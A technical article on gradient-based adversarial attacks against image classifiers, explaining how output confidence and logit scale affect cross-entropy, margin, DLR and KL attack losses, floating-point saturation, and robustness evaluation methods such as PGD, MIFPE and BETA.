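# Output confidence, attack losses and the strength of gradient-based adversarial attacks on classifiers

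## Background: output confidence, attacks and the loss they maximise

A classifier is a function, now usually a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can make an otherwise accurate classifier err, and researchers measure how well it resists such changes by attacking it. Most attacks are gradient-based. They compute a number called the attack loss from the classifier's outputs, work out which change to the input would raise it, and change the input that way. The same outputs contain the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its prediction. Confidence can therefore affect how well an attack works, even when it does not affect which inputs the classifier gets wrong.

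### Logits, softmax and confidence

For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, take the largest of these probabilities as the classifier's confidence.

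Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and a picture of a cat gets the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts "cat" with a confidence of 66.5%. Multiplying all three logits by 10 gives 20, 10 and 0. The prediction is still "cat", but the confidence rises to 99.995%, while dog gets about 0.00005 and fox about two parts in a billion. Dividing the original logits by 10 instead gives probabilities of 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301. The prediction is again "cat", but the confidence is barely above the one-third that a uniform guess would give.

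The factor in this example is the logit scale. Multiplying the logits by a positive factor never changes which one is largest, so the prediction stays the same on every input. The inverse of the logit scale is the temperature $T$, which Guo and colleagues use to correct a network's confidence after training. As $T$ goes to infinity, the confidence falls to $1/K$, and as $T$ goes to zero, it rises to 1, while the accuracy stays the same. Confidence saturation occurs when the predicted class has a probability so close to 1 that any loss built on softmax is almost flat.

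Trained networks also differ in confidence without anyone rescaling them. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on the same dataset of photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but highly overconfident. Part of their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, which happens early, further training can still lower the loss by making the same predictions more confidently. Some of a network's confidence may therefore have little to do with where its class boundaries lie.

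### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define adversarial examples broadly, as inputs designed to force an erroneous output. Most research also limits how far the input can be changed, so that a changed input $x'$ counts as adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong and its distance from the original $x$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget.

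The meaning of $\epsilon$ depends on the norm used to measure distance. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, though all of them may change at once. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common $\ell_\infty$ value of $\epsilon$ is 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

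The budget has to be small because the definition assumes that the change does not alter the image's true class. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real attackers poorly, but defend these budgets as precise enough to study. They also expect a classifier that fails under norm budgets to fail under more realistic attacks.

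The attacks discussed here are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. Most are untargeted, so they succeed if the network predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong class.

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it stays correct at every point within the budget. This is intractable to compute for most networks, so researchers run an attack instead and report the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right afterwards. In papers, "robust accuracy" means this measured share.

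### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as the problem of finding the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that maximises the loss $L(x+\delta, y)$, where $y$ is the true class. They search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss by descending the negative loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used first-order attack, meaning one that relies on gradients alone.

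1. **Random start.** Add random noise to the input, within the budget.
2. **Gradient.** Run the current input through the network, compute the attack loss, and use backpropagation to find its derivative with respect to every pixel.
3. **Step.** Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, move every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, divide the gradient by its length and move the whole image a distance $\alpha$ along it.
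4. **Projection.** If the result lies outside the budget, return it to the nearest point inside. For $\ell_\infty$ this means clipping each pixel; for $\ell_2$ it means shrinking the perturbation to length $\epsilon$. Pixel values must also stay in their valid range.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

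with $\Pi$ for the projection.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and steps of size 2. A pixel with an original value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and its derivative stays positive, the next three steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection pulls the last value back to 108. Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps during training and twenty in their hardest test.

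The sign step discards the size of the derivative. A pixel with a derivative of 0.5 moves as far as one with a derivative of 0.0000005, and a pixel stays where it is only if its derivative is exactly zero. None of the four steps depends on whether the classifier has made a mistake. The attacker can check for mistakes along the way, but only the loss guides the search.

### Three attack losses

Gradient-based attacks cannot maximise the classification error directly, because the error is always 0 or 1 and so has no useful gradient. They instead maximise a substitute loss that should increase as the classifier gets closer to an error.

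The usual substitute is the cross-entropy loss, which is also the loss that most classifiers are trained to minimise:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x', y) = -\log p_y(x') = -z_y + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

It needs the true label $y$ and the probability that softmax gives to that class.

The margin loss skips softmax and compares logits directly:

$$L_{\mathrm{margin}}(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Computing the margin loss requires the label and access to the logits. The loss is negative while the true class has the highest logit and positive once another class has a higher one. It goes back to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), and many papers call it the CW loss. The name "margin loss" appears in a review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Carlini and Wagner worked with targeted attacks, so their version measures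 how far the logit of the chosen wrong class is below the highest logit, and the attack reduces that gap to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the untargeted form above.

The KL-divergence loss uses no label. It compares the probabilities on the perturbed input with the clean output, meaning the probabilities on the original input:

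$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}(x, x') = \sum_{i} p_i(x) \log \frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x')}$$

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a training method in which this kind of loss is central. Zhang and colleagues write it as a general loss between the two outputs and use the cross-entropy between the two probability vectors in their experiments. While the clean output stays fixed, the cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so an attack gets the same gradients from either. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero at the original input, so its gradient there is also zero. An attack that started there would never move, so Zhang and colleagues start with a small random displacement.

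To compare the three, suppose a perturbation changes the cat picture's logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1.5, 1.4, 0). The classifier still predicts "cat", but barely. The last two columns show the same pictures with all logits multiplied by 10.

| Attack loss | Needs | Clean | Perturbed | Clean, logits × 10 | Perturbed, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | label, softmax probability | 0.408 | 0.755 | 0.00005 | 0.313 |
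| Margin | label, logits | −1 | −0.1 | −10 | −1 |
| KL divergence | clean output, perturbed output | 0 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.313 |

Both versions of the classifier give the same answers on both pictures, yet every non-zero entry changes with the logit scale. The margin is multiplied by exactly 10, while the other two quantities do not change by a fixed factor.

The losses also differ in how closely they reflect whether the classifier is wrong. For example, an attack on an image of a cat might be able to reach two points within the budget. The probabilities for cat, dog and fox are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at point A, and 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01 at point B, so only B is an adversarial example. Cross-entropy is nevertheless higher at A (0.916 against 0.799) because it depends only on the probability of cat, so an attack that maximised it perfectly would choose A. The margin loss ranks the points correctly,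 at −0.29 for A and +0.18 for B. Cross-entropy can misrank points in this way only when there are more than two classes. Its value then determines whether the classifier is right only at the extremes: below $\log 2$ the classifier must be right, and above $\log K$ it must be wrong. The KL divergence is even less closely tied to the decision, since it measures how far the output has moved and not whether it has crossed into another class.

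### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, which produces an input that anyone can check. An attack may fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because it took too few steps, used a bad step size or maximised an unhelpful loss. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them.

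Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound. Inputs on which an attack succeeds are certainly not robust, but a better attack might also succeed on some of the inputs still counted as robust. Carlini and Wagner contrast attacks with formal proofs, which give a lower bound on robustness but are much harder to carry out, and warn that a weak attack can give an upper bound too loose to be useful. For example, one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, all with the same perturbation budget. Its true robust accuracy may be lower than 45.8%.

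Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless to the attack. The designers of a defence may cause it by accident, for instance by including a layer that has no usable derivative. Vanishing gradients are another form of it. Because the adversarial examples are still there, an attacker may reach them with a different loss, with a gradient-free attack that only queries the outputs, or with examples made on another network. Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as strong evidence of masking, because the attacker with more information should not do worse.

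Published evaluations have repeatedly gone wrong this way. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that most of the defences it surveys eventually proved ineffective against stronger attacks. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu et al., 2025) states that PGD with the cross-entropy loss frequently overestimates robustness, and that AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, has become the de facto standard for benchmarks. However, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines thirteen published defences, stresses that some of the techniques may well add robustness, but less than first reported.

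Multiplying a classifier's logits by 10 raises its confidence but doesn't change its predicted class on any input. The original and scaled classifiers therefore have exactly the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy. If an attack gives different robust accuracies for them, the whole difference comes from the attack. This raises the question of whether the same attack tests two models equally hard when they differ in confidence.

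Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final cross-entropy values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. The clustering is evidence that PGD maximises cross-entropy consistently on those networks. It does not show whether cross-entropy remains a good guide to errors on a network with a very different logit scale. Comparing two separately trained networks is harder still, because their true robust accuracies may also differ, so a gap in measured robust accuracy could come from the models, the attack, or both.

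## Theory: how the gradients of cross-entropy and margin losses depend on confidence

The PGD update uses the attack loss only through its gradient with respect to the input. If two classifiers have the same adversarial examples but differ in confidence, PGD can behave differently on them only because confidence affects that gradient. Confidence changes both the length and the direction of the cross-entropy gradient, and these changes have different consequences.

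### The cross-entropy gradient

Differentiating $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to the input gives

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j} p_j \nabla_x z_j$$

The softmax probabilities appear because $p_j$ is the derivative of the logarithm with respect to $z_j$. They sum to 1, so $-\nabla_x z_y$ equals $-\sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_y$. Moving it inside the sum makes the term for the true class zero and leaves

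$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}} = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

Each term points in the direction in which wrong class $j$ gains fastest on the true class, and its weight is the probability of class $j$. The weights add up to $1 - p_y$, which can go in front:

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}} = (1 - p_y) \sum_{j \neq y} q_j \nabla_x (z_j - z_y), \qquad q_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k}}$$

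The shares $q_j$ sum to 1 and do not depend on the true-class logit. For the cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, the factor $1 - p_y$ is 0.335, dog's share is 0.731 and fox's is 0.269. If the cat logit were 12 instead of 2, the factor would drop to about 0.00002, but the shares would not change.

Both kinds of PGD step use only the sign or the direction of the gradient, so they discard the positive factor $1 - p_y$. In exact arithmetic, high confidence alone therefore does not stop PGD. A classifier that is 99.9999999% confident produces the same step as one that is 67% confident if the shares and the logit gradients are the same. Unlike PGD in its usual form, an attack that added the raw gradient times a fixed step size would move very slowly on the first classifier.

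### Logit scale and the direction of the gradient

Multiplying all logits by a logit scale $s$ changes the shares as well as the length:

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}} = s\,(1 - p_y) \sum_{j \neq y} q_j \nabla_x (z_j - z_y), \qquad q_j = \frac{e^{s z_j}}{\sum_{k \neq y} e^{s z_k}}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability after scaling, while the logits in the formula are the original ones. As $s$ grows, the share of the runner-up, the wrong class with the largest logit, approaches 1, and the gradient points towards that class alone. As $s$ shrinks to zero, the share of every wrong class approaches $1/(K-1)$, and the attack lowers the true logit relative to the average of all the others. In that limit, the runner-up's share is 1/9 on CIFAR-10 and 1/999 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

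Suppose that brightening one pixel of the cat picture raises $z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}}$ at a rate of 1 and lowers $z_{\text{fox}} - z_{\text{cat}}$ at a rate of 2.

| Logit scale | Length factor $s(1-p_y)$ | Share of dog | Share of fox | Weighted average of the rates | Sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.525 | 0.475 | −0.425 | darken |
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.731 | 0.269 | +0.193 | brighten |
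| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | +0.9999 | brighten |

The length factor is smallest at a scale of 10, where the step is the best one for reaching "dog". At a scale of 0.1 the length factor is not close to zero, but PGD moves the pixel in the opposite direction. Low confidence can therefore weaken an attack even when no gradient vanishes, because the step is partly directed toward classes that the attack is unlikely to reach.

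Concentrating on the runner-up is not always right either, because the class with the second-largest logit may not have the nearest boundary. Another class may gain on the true class much faster as the input changes. With two classes, the single wrong class has a share of 1 at every logit scale, so PGD takes the same sign steps on cross-entropy as on the margin loss. The KL-divergence loss has different weights, which also depend on the clean output.

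### What goes wrong in 32-bit arithmetic

Computers usually calculate these probabilities with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and there the size of $1 - p_y$ does matter. Take two classes and a correctly classified input whose true logit exceeds the wrong one by a gap $\Delta$. Softmax gives

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient of the true logit by $p_y - 1$ and the gradient of the wrong logit by $p_w$. These weights should be equal in size and opposite in sign, but in 32-bit arithmetic their sizes differ because representable numbers are spaced much farther apart near 1 than near 0.

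The next 32-bit number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$. Once $e^{-\Delta}$ falls below half of that spacing, $2^{-24}$ or about 0.00000006, the sum $1 + e^{-\Delta}$ rounds to 1. This happens at a gap of $24 \log 2$, about 16.6. The probability $p_y$ is then exactly 1 and the true-class term of the gradient is exactly 0. The wrong-class term stays nonzero up to a gap of about 103, because 32-bit numbers near zero go down to $2^{-149}$. Beyond that gap it underflows, meaning that it is too small to store and becomes 0.

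| Logit gap | Exact size of both weights | True-class weight in 32 bits | Wrong-class weight in 32 bits | What the step follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | the difference of the two logits |
| 15 | $3.06 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.58 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.06 \times 10^{-7}$ | a slightly distorted difference |
| 20 | $2.06 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0 | $2.06 \times 10^{-9}$ | the wrong logit alone |
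| 110 | $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$ | 0 | 0 | nothing |

Between 16.6 and 103, PGD still moves the input, but it follows only the gradient of the wrong logit and leaves out that of the true one. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the wrong logit at a rate of 1 and the true logit at a rate of 3. PGD should darken the pixel, because brightening it raises the true logit faster than the wrong one. Without the true-class term, only the rate of 1 remains, so PGD brightens the pixel. Checking the gradient for zeros will not reveal this error, because the remaining term is nonzero and the sign step still moves the pixel by the full step size. Above 103, both terms are zero, and PGD stays at its random starting point.

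Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, give the underflow thresholds as 16.64 for 16-bit numbers, 103.28 for 32-bit and 744.44 for 64-bit. Their 16-bit threshold matches the 32-bit rounding threshold above because $2^{-24}$ happens to be both the smallest positive 16-bit number and half the spacing above 1 in the 32-bit format. Yu and Xu also write the gradient with the largest logit subtracted from all the others, as in the sum over wrong classes. A program that calculated it in that form would avoid the first failure, because it would never compute $p_y - 1$.

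These gaps are extreme. A gap of 16.6 means a confidence of about 99.999994%, and the cat picture has a gap of only 10 even after its logits are multiplied by 10. Yu and Xu plotted the gap between the two largest logits for three published CIFAR-10 defences. The gap did not exceed 10 in the TRADES model and stayed below about 1 in a model with normalised features and weights (hypersphere embedding). Most gaps were in the thousands in the third model, which came from a method called neural level sets. Underflow can explain a failed attack on the third model but not on the other two.

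### Leaving out softmax: the margin and DLR losses

The simplest remedy is the margin loss, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{margin}} = \nabla_x (z_r - z_y)$$

where $r$ is the wrong class with the largest logit. No probability appears in it, so there is nothing to saturate. A logit scale of $s$ multiplies the gradient by $s$, which the sign step discards. Croce and Hein point out that the loss itself still changes with the scale, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Someone would have to push the logits or their derivatives to the limits of the number format, which is far beyond a gap of 16.6.

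The drawback of the margin loss is that its gradient leaves out every wrong class except the runner-up. If two wrong classes are close together, the runner-up can change from one step to the next. The attack may then push towards dog, then towards fox, and undo part of its progress each time. Cross-entropy at a moderate logit scale would push towards both at once.

Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to be unaffected by the scale. Writing $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq z_{(3)}$ for the three largest logits,

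$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Adding a constant to all logits leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying all logits by $s$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $s$, so neither operation changes the DLR loss or the predicted class. For the cat picture, the loss is −0.5 and remains −0.5 when all logits are 10 times larger. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for any correctly classified input and is positive only for misclassified inputs.

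The denominator has a gradient of its own, which adds a side effect. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the gap between the first and second logits to the gap between the first and third. For a correctly classified input the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{1}{z_y - z_{(3)}} \nabla_x \left( z_{(2)} - (1 - \rho)\, z_y - \rho\, z_{(3)} \right)$$

The attack raises the runner-up's logit, but it lowers both the true class's logit and the third class's. For the cat picture $\rho$ is 0.5, so PGD gives equal weight to lowering fox and lowering cat. If fox drops from 0 to −2 while cat and dog stay at 2 and 1, the DLR loss rises from −0.5 to −0.25, but the picture is no closer to being misclassified. The weight on the third class shrinks near the boundary, where $\rho$ goes to zero and the gradient direction approaches that of the margin loss.

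The DLR loss also needs at least three classes. With two, there is no third logit, and using the second in its place would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified input, with a gradient of zero. The targeted version compares the true logit with that of the target class. It needs at least four classes because it replaces $z_{(3)}$ in the denominator with the average of $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$. Without the average, the loss would be constant whenever the target class had the third-largest logit.

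The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), does not use a loss. It estimates the input's distance to the boundary with each wrong class by dividing the logit gap by the size of that gap's gradient. Scaling the logits multiplies both by the same factor, so the estimate does not change. FAB moves towards the class with the smallest estimated distance, and Croce and Hein prove that its output is the same after any positive rescaling or shift of the logits. It is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

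### Dividing the logits by their top gap

Another way is to keep cross-entropy and correct the logits before softmax. Yu and Xu define the MIFPE loss (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors") as

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\left( \frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y \right), \qquad \Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$$

with $T$ set to about 1. Whatever the original logit scale, the two largest logits are now $T$ apart. For a correctly classified input with ten classes and $T = 1$, the rescaled confidence must lie between 23% and 73%, so the loss can neither saturate nor go flat through lack of confidence.

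Backpropagation must treat $\Delta$ as a constant, not as a function of the input. With two classes, for example, the rescaled gap is 1 for every correctly classified input, so the loss is always 0.313 and differentiating through $\Delta$ would give a gradient of exactly zero. With $\Delta$ held constant, the attack uses the ordinary cross-entropy gradient at a logit scale that it recomputes at each step.

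Unlike the margin and DLR losses, MIFPE keeps every class in the gradient. To test whether that matters, Yu and Xu attacked the TRADES model with cross-entropy using only a set number of logits, from 3 to 10. The attack got stronger with more logits, though robust accuracy varied by little more than one percentage point. The comparison is confounded because they removed classes by raising the logit scale until the probabilities underflowed, so the runs with fewer logits also had the most extreme confidence. On the same model, the margin loss, which uses two logits, gave a stronger attack than ordinary cross-entropy, which uses all ten. Dropping classes may weaken the attack, but evidently by less than using cross-entropy at the wrong scale does.

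It is less clear why MIFPE works on models whose gaps are far below the underflow threshold. Yu and Xu attribute the effect to rounding errors, which they calculate to be smallest near $T = 1$. They also ran the attack at a range of fixed $T$ values in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Robust accuracy varied with $T in much the same way at all three precisions, except for the point at which the attack collapsed. They conclude that extra precision does not solve the problem. But the result also counts against their explanation, because rounding errors are hundreds of millions of times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, so an effect caused by rounding should have almost disappeared.

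The shares $q_j$ provide an explanation that does not depend on rounding. Suppose an attack has brought the logits to 1.00 for the true class, 0.95 for the runner-up and 0.50 for a third class. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the third class 39% of the gradient's weight, although the runner-up's logit is almost equal to the true class's. MIFPE divides the logits by the gap of 0.05, which makes the third class's logit nine lower than the runner-up's and cuts its share to about 0.01%. MIFPE therefore behaves like the margin loss close to the boundary, but still spreads the weight among the other classes further away.

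Yu and Xu's observations are consistent with this. On inputs where the cross-entropy attack failed and the MIFPE attack succeeded, the true logit's lead under cross-entropy shrank almost to zero within a few steps and then stayed just above it, while under MIFPE it passed smoothly through zero. They again suspect rounding near the boundary. Because they selected the inputs by outcome, the curves are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

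### T-MIFPE and its optimal factor

The value $T = 1$ came from experiments. Yu and colleagues derive a replacement, $t^*$, which they recompute at every step and use in a loss called T-MIFPE. Their derivation starts by splitting the gradient into gaps between neighbouring logits. For a correctly classified input, every wrong class's distance from the top includes the gap between first and second place. The term for that gap therefore collects the weight of all the wrong classes together, and with a logit scale of $c = t/\Delta$ it is

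$$c\,(1 - p_{(1)})\, \nabla_x (z_{(2)} - z_{(1)})$$

where $p_{(1)}$ is the confidence after rescaling. The sign of $z_{(2)} - z_{(1)}$ cannot change without changing the prediction, so this is the term that the attack most needs to get right. Yu and colleagues bound its relative error by

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{\left| c\,(1 - p_{(1)})\, \nabla_x (z_{(2)} - z_{(1)}) \right|}$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error that the number format can introduce. If $\epsilon_{\max}$ and the logit gradient do not depend on $t$, the bound is smallest where

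$$g(t) = \frac{t}{\Delta}\,(1 - p_{(1)})$$

is largest. Raising $t$ increases the first factor but also the confidence, which reduces the second. The product goes to zero at both ends, so there is a maximum in between.

To find it, let $a_j = (z_{(1)} - z_{(j)})/\Delta$ be the number of top gaps by which the class in place $j$ trails the leader, so that $a_2 = 1$. Then $p_{(1)} = 1/B$ with

$$B = 1 + \sum_{j \geq 2} e^{-a_j t}, \qquad A = \sum_{j \geq 2} a_j e^{-a_j t}$$

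and setting the derivative of $g$ to zero gives

$$t^* = \frac{B(B - 1)}{A}$$

Both $A$ and $B$ contain $t$, so this equation has to be solved numerically. Yu and colleagues describe the function that determines the sign of the derivative as linear in $t$, which overlooks that $A$ and $B$ depend on $t$. With two classes the equation reduces to $t^* = 1 + e^{-t^*}$, whose solution is about 1.28. For the cat picture, $t^*$ is about 1.14 and the rescaled confidence is 70%. Multiplying the picture's logits by 10 changes neither value, because the $a_j$ are ratios.

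Moving from $T = 1$ to $t^*$ lowers the error bound by only a little over 3% in the two-class case and about 1% for the cat picture. We would therefore expect T-MIFPE's measured advantage over MIFPE to be small, as it is.

The bound also depends on a strong assumption by Yu and colleagues, that $\epsilon_{\max}$ is $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers of any size. That is about right for a number near 1, such as $p_y$ before the program subtracts 1 from it. A floating-point number near zero has a much smaller absolute error, so the bound is far too pessimistic for the wrong-class weights until they come close to underflow. The derivation covers a single step and treats the logit gradient as a constant, which is reasonable because rescaling the loss does not change the network. It ignores how the shares of the other classes change. It also does not show that $t^*$, which is optimal for this bound,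 is optimal for finding adversarial examples.

Once an untargeted attack has succeeded, the relevant factor becomes $c\,p_{(1)}$, which keeps growing with $t$. Yu and colleagues then raise $t$ to the largest value at which the true class's probability does not underflow, with a minimum of 1. An attacker who checks for misclassification at every step has already counted the input as broken by then. Yu and colleagues derive similar rules for targeted attacks but tested only untargeted ones.

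### Maximising cross-entropy can miss an error

Numerical precision and gradient direction both affect how well PGD maximizes the loss. Even if PGD finds the maximum, it can miss a misclassified point, because cross-entropy is sometimes higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one, as it was for the two perturbed cat pictures in the background section. For example, if the first class is the true one, a point with output probabilities (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) is classified correctly and has a loss of 1.08, while a point with (0.45, 0.55, 0) is misclassified and has a loss of only 0.80.

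Whether this happens depends on the logit scale. Multiplying the logits by anything above about 3 reverses the order of the two points, and at a scale of 10 the correct point has a loss of 0.91 and the error a loss of 2.13. More generally, an error with a margin loss of $m$ has a cross-entropy of at least $\log(1 + e^{sm})$ at logit scale $s$. This exceeds $\log K$, the upper bound for correctly classified points, when $s$ is greater than $\log(K-1)/m$. A high logit scale therefore makes cross-entropy a better guide to errors but also brings the rounding threshold nearer. The misranking occurs at low confidence, where rounding is not a problem.

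Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, published a counterexample for any large number of classes. With the first class as the true one, their two outputs are

$$A = \left( \tfrac{1}{K} + \epsilon,\ \tfrac{1}{K} - \epsilon,\ \tfrac{1}{K},\ \dots,\ \tfrac{1}{K} \right), \qquad B = \left( \tfrac{1}{2} - \epsilon,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,\ 0,\ \dots,\ 0 \right)$$

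where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number and not the perturbation budget. Output $A$ is correct and $B$ is wrong. As $K$ grows and $\epsilon$ shrinks, the cross-entropy of $A$ rises without limit, while that of $B$ stays near $\log 2$, or 0.69. With 1,000 classes and an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001, the values are 6.8 and 0.69. The example proves that cross-entropy carries no guarantee even for a perfect optimiser. How often trained networks offer an attack such a choice is an empirical matter that it does not address.

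Robey and colleagues trace the problem to attackers' use of a loss meant for training. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error, so a trainer who makes it small also makes the error small. But an attacker wants a large error, and a large upper bound does not guarantee one. They propose that the trainer keep cross-entropy and the attacker maximise $z_j - z_y$ over all wrong classes $j$ and all perturbations within the budget. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example. If it is negative, no adversarial example exists within the budget, since an error requires some wrong logit to exceed the true one.

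Their attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. Each search has a fixed target, so the loss cannot switch to a different runner-up class partway through. With $K$ classes, this takes $K - 1$ searches, or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. The guarantee assumes that each search finds the true maximum. Gradient steps on a neural network may not find it, so BETA can fail even when an adversarial example exists.

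On nine highly robust CIFAR-10 models, Robey and colleagues found that the robust accuracy measured with 30 steps of BETA differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points. One of AutoAttack's targeted attacks, run for 30 steps with the targeted DLR loss, did as well as BETA or slightly better. The comparison supports searching class by class with a loss based on logit differences, but it gives no reason to prefer the plain margin to the DLR version.

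The margin loss is a sound guide within one classifier, but its values do not reliably rank different classifiers. For example, one classifier might get every input right by a tiny margin, with a loss of −0.001 on each, while another gets 99% of inputs just barely wrong and the remaining 1% right with a loss of −1,000. The second has an average loss of about −10, so it looks far better. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for worst-case losses under a perturbation budget. With cross-entropy, the margin loss or the DLR loss, a classifier whose robust error is close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with no robust error. They show that only the classification error itself and trivial variants of it always rank classifiers correctly, and they find pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that are ranked in the wrong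 order by cross-entropy. An attacker can use any of these losses to search for errors, but comparing models requires counting the errors.

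## KL-divergence losses: analysis and training experiments

The KL-divergence loss compares the classifier's output on the perturbed image with its output on the clean image rather than with the label, so the loss depends on the classifier's confidence on the clean image. This matters most in TRADES, which runs a KL attack during training, so a poor attack can affect the final model.

### The gradient

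Let $p$ be the clean output, $p'$ the perturbed output and $z'$ the perturbed logits. Only the term $-\sum_i p_i \log p'_i$ changes during the attack, and differentiating it with respect to one perturbed logit, in the same way as for cross-entropy, gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z'_j} = -p_j + p'_j \sum_i p_i = p'_j - p_j$$

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, give a longer expression that simplifies to the same difference. Because the differences sum to zero over the classes, the gradient with respect to the input is

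$$\nabla_{x'} L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{j \neq y} (p'_j - p_j)\, \nabla_{x'} (z'_j - z'_y)$$

The cross-entropy gradient is the same sum with weights $p'_j$, which are never negative. The KL loss subtracts the clean probability from each weight, so it pushes a wrong class down if that class's probability is below its clean value.

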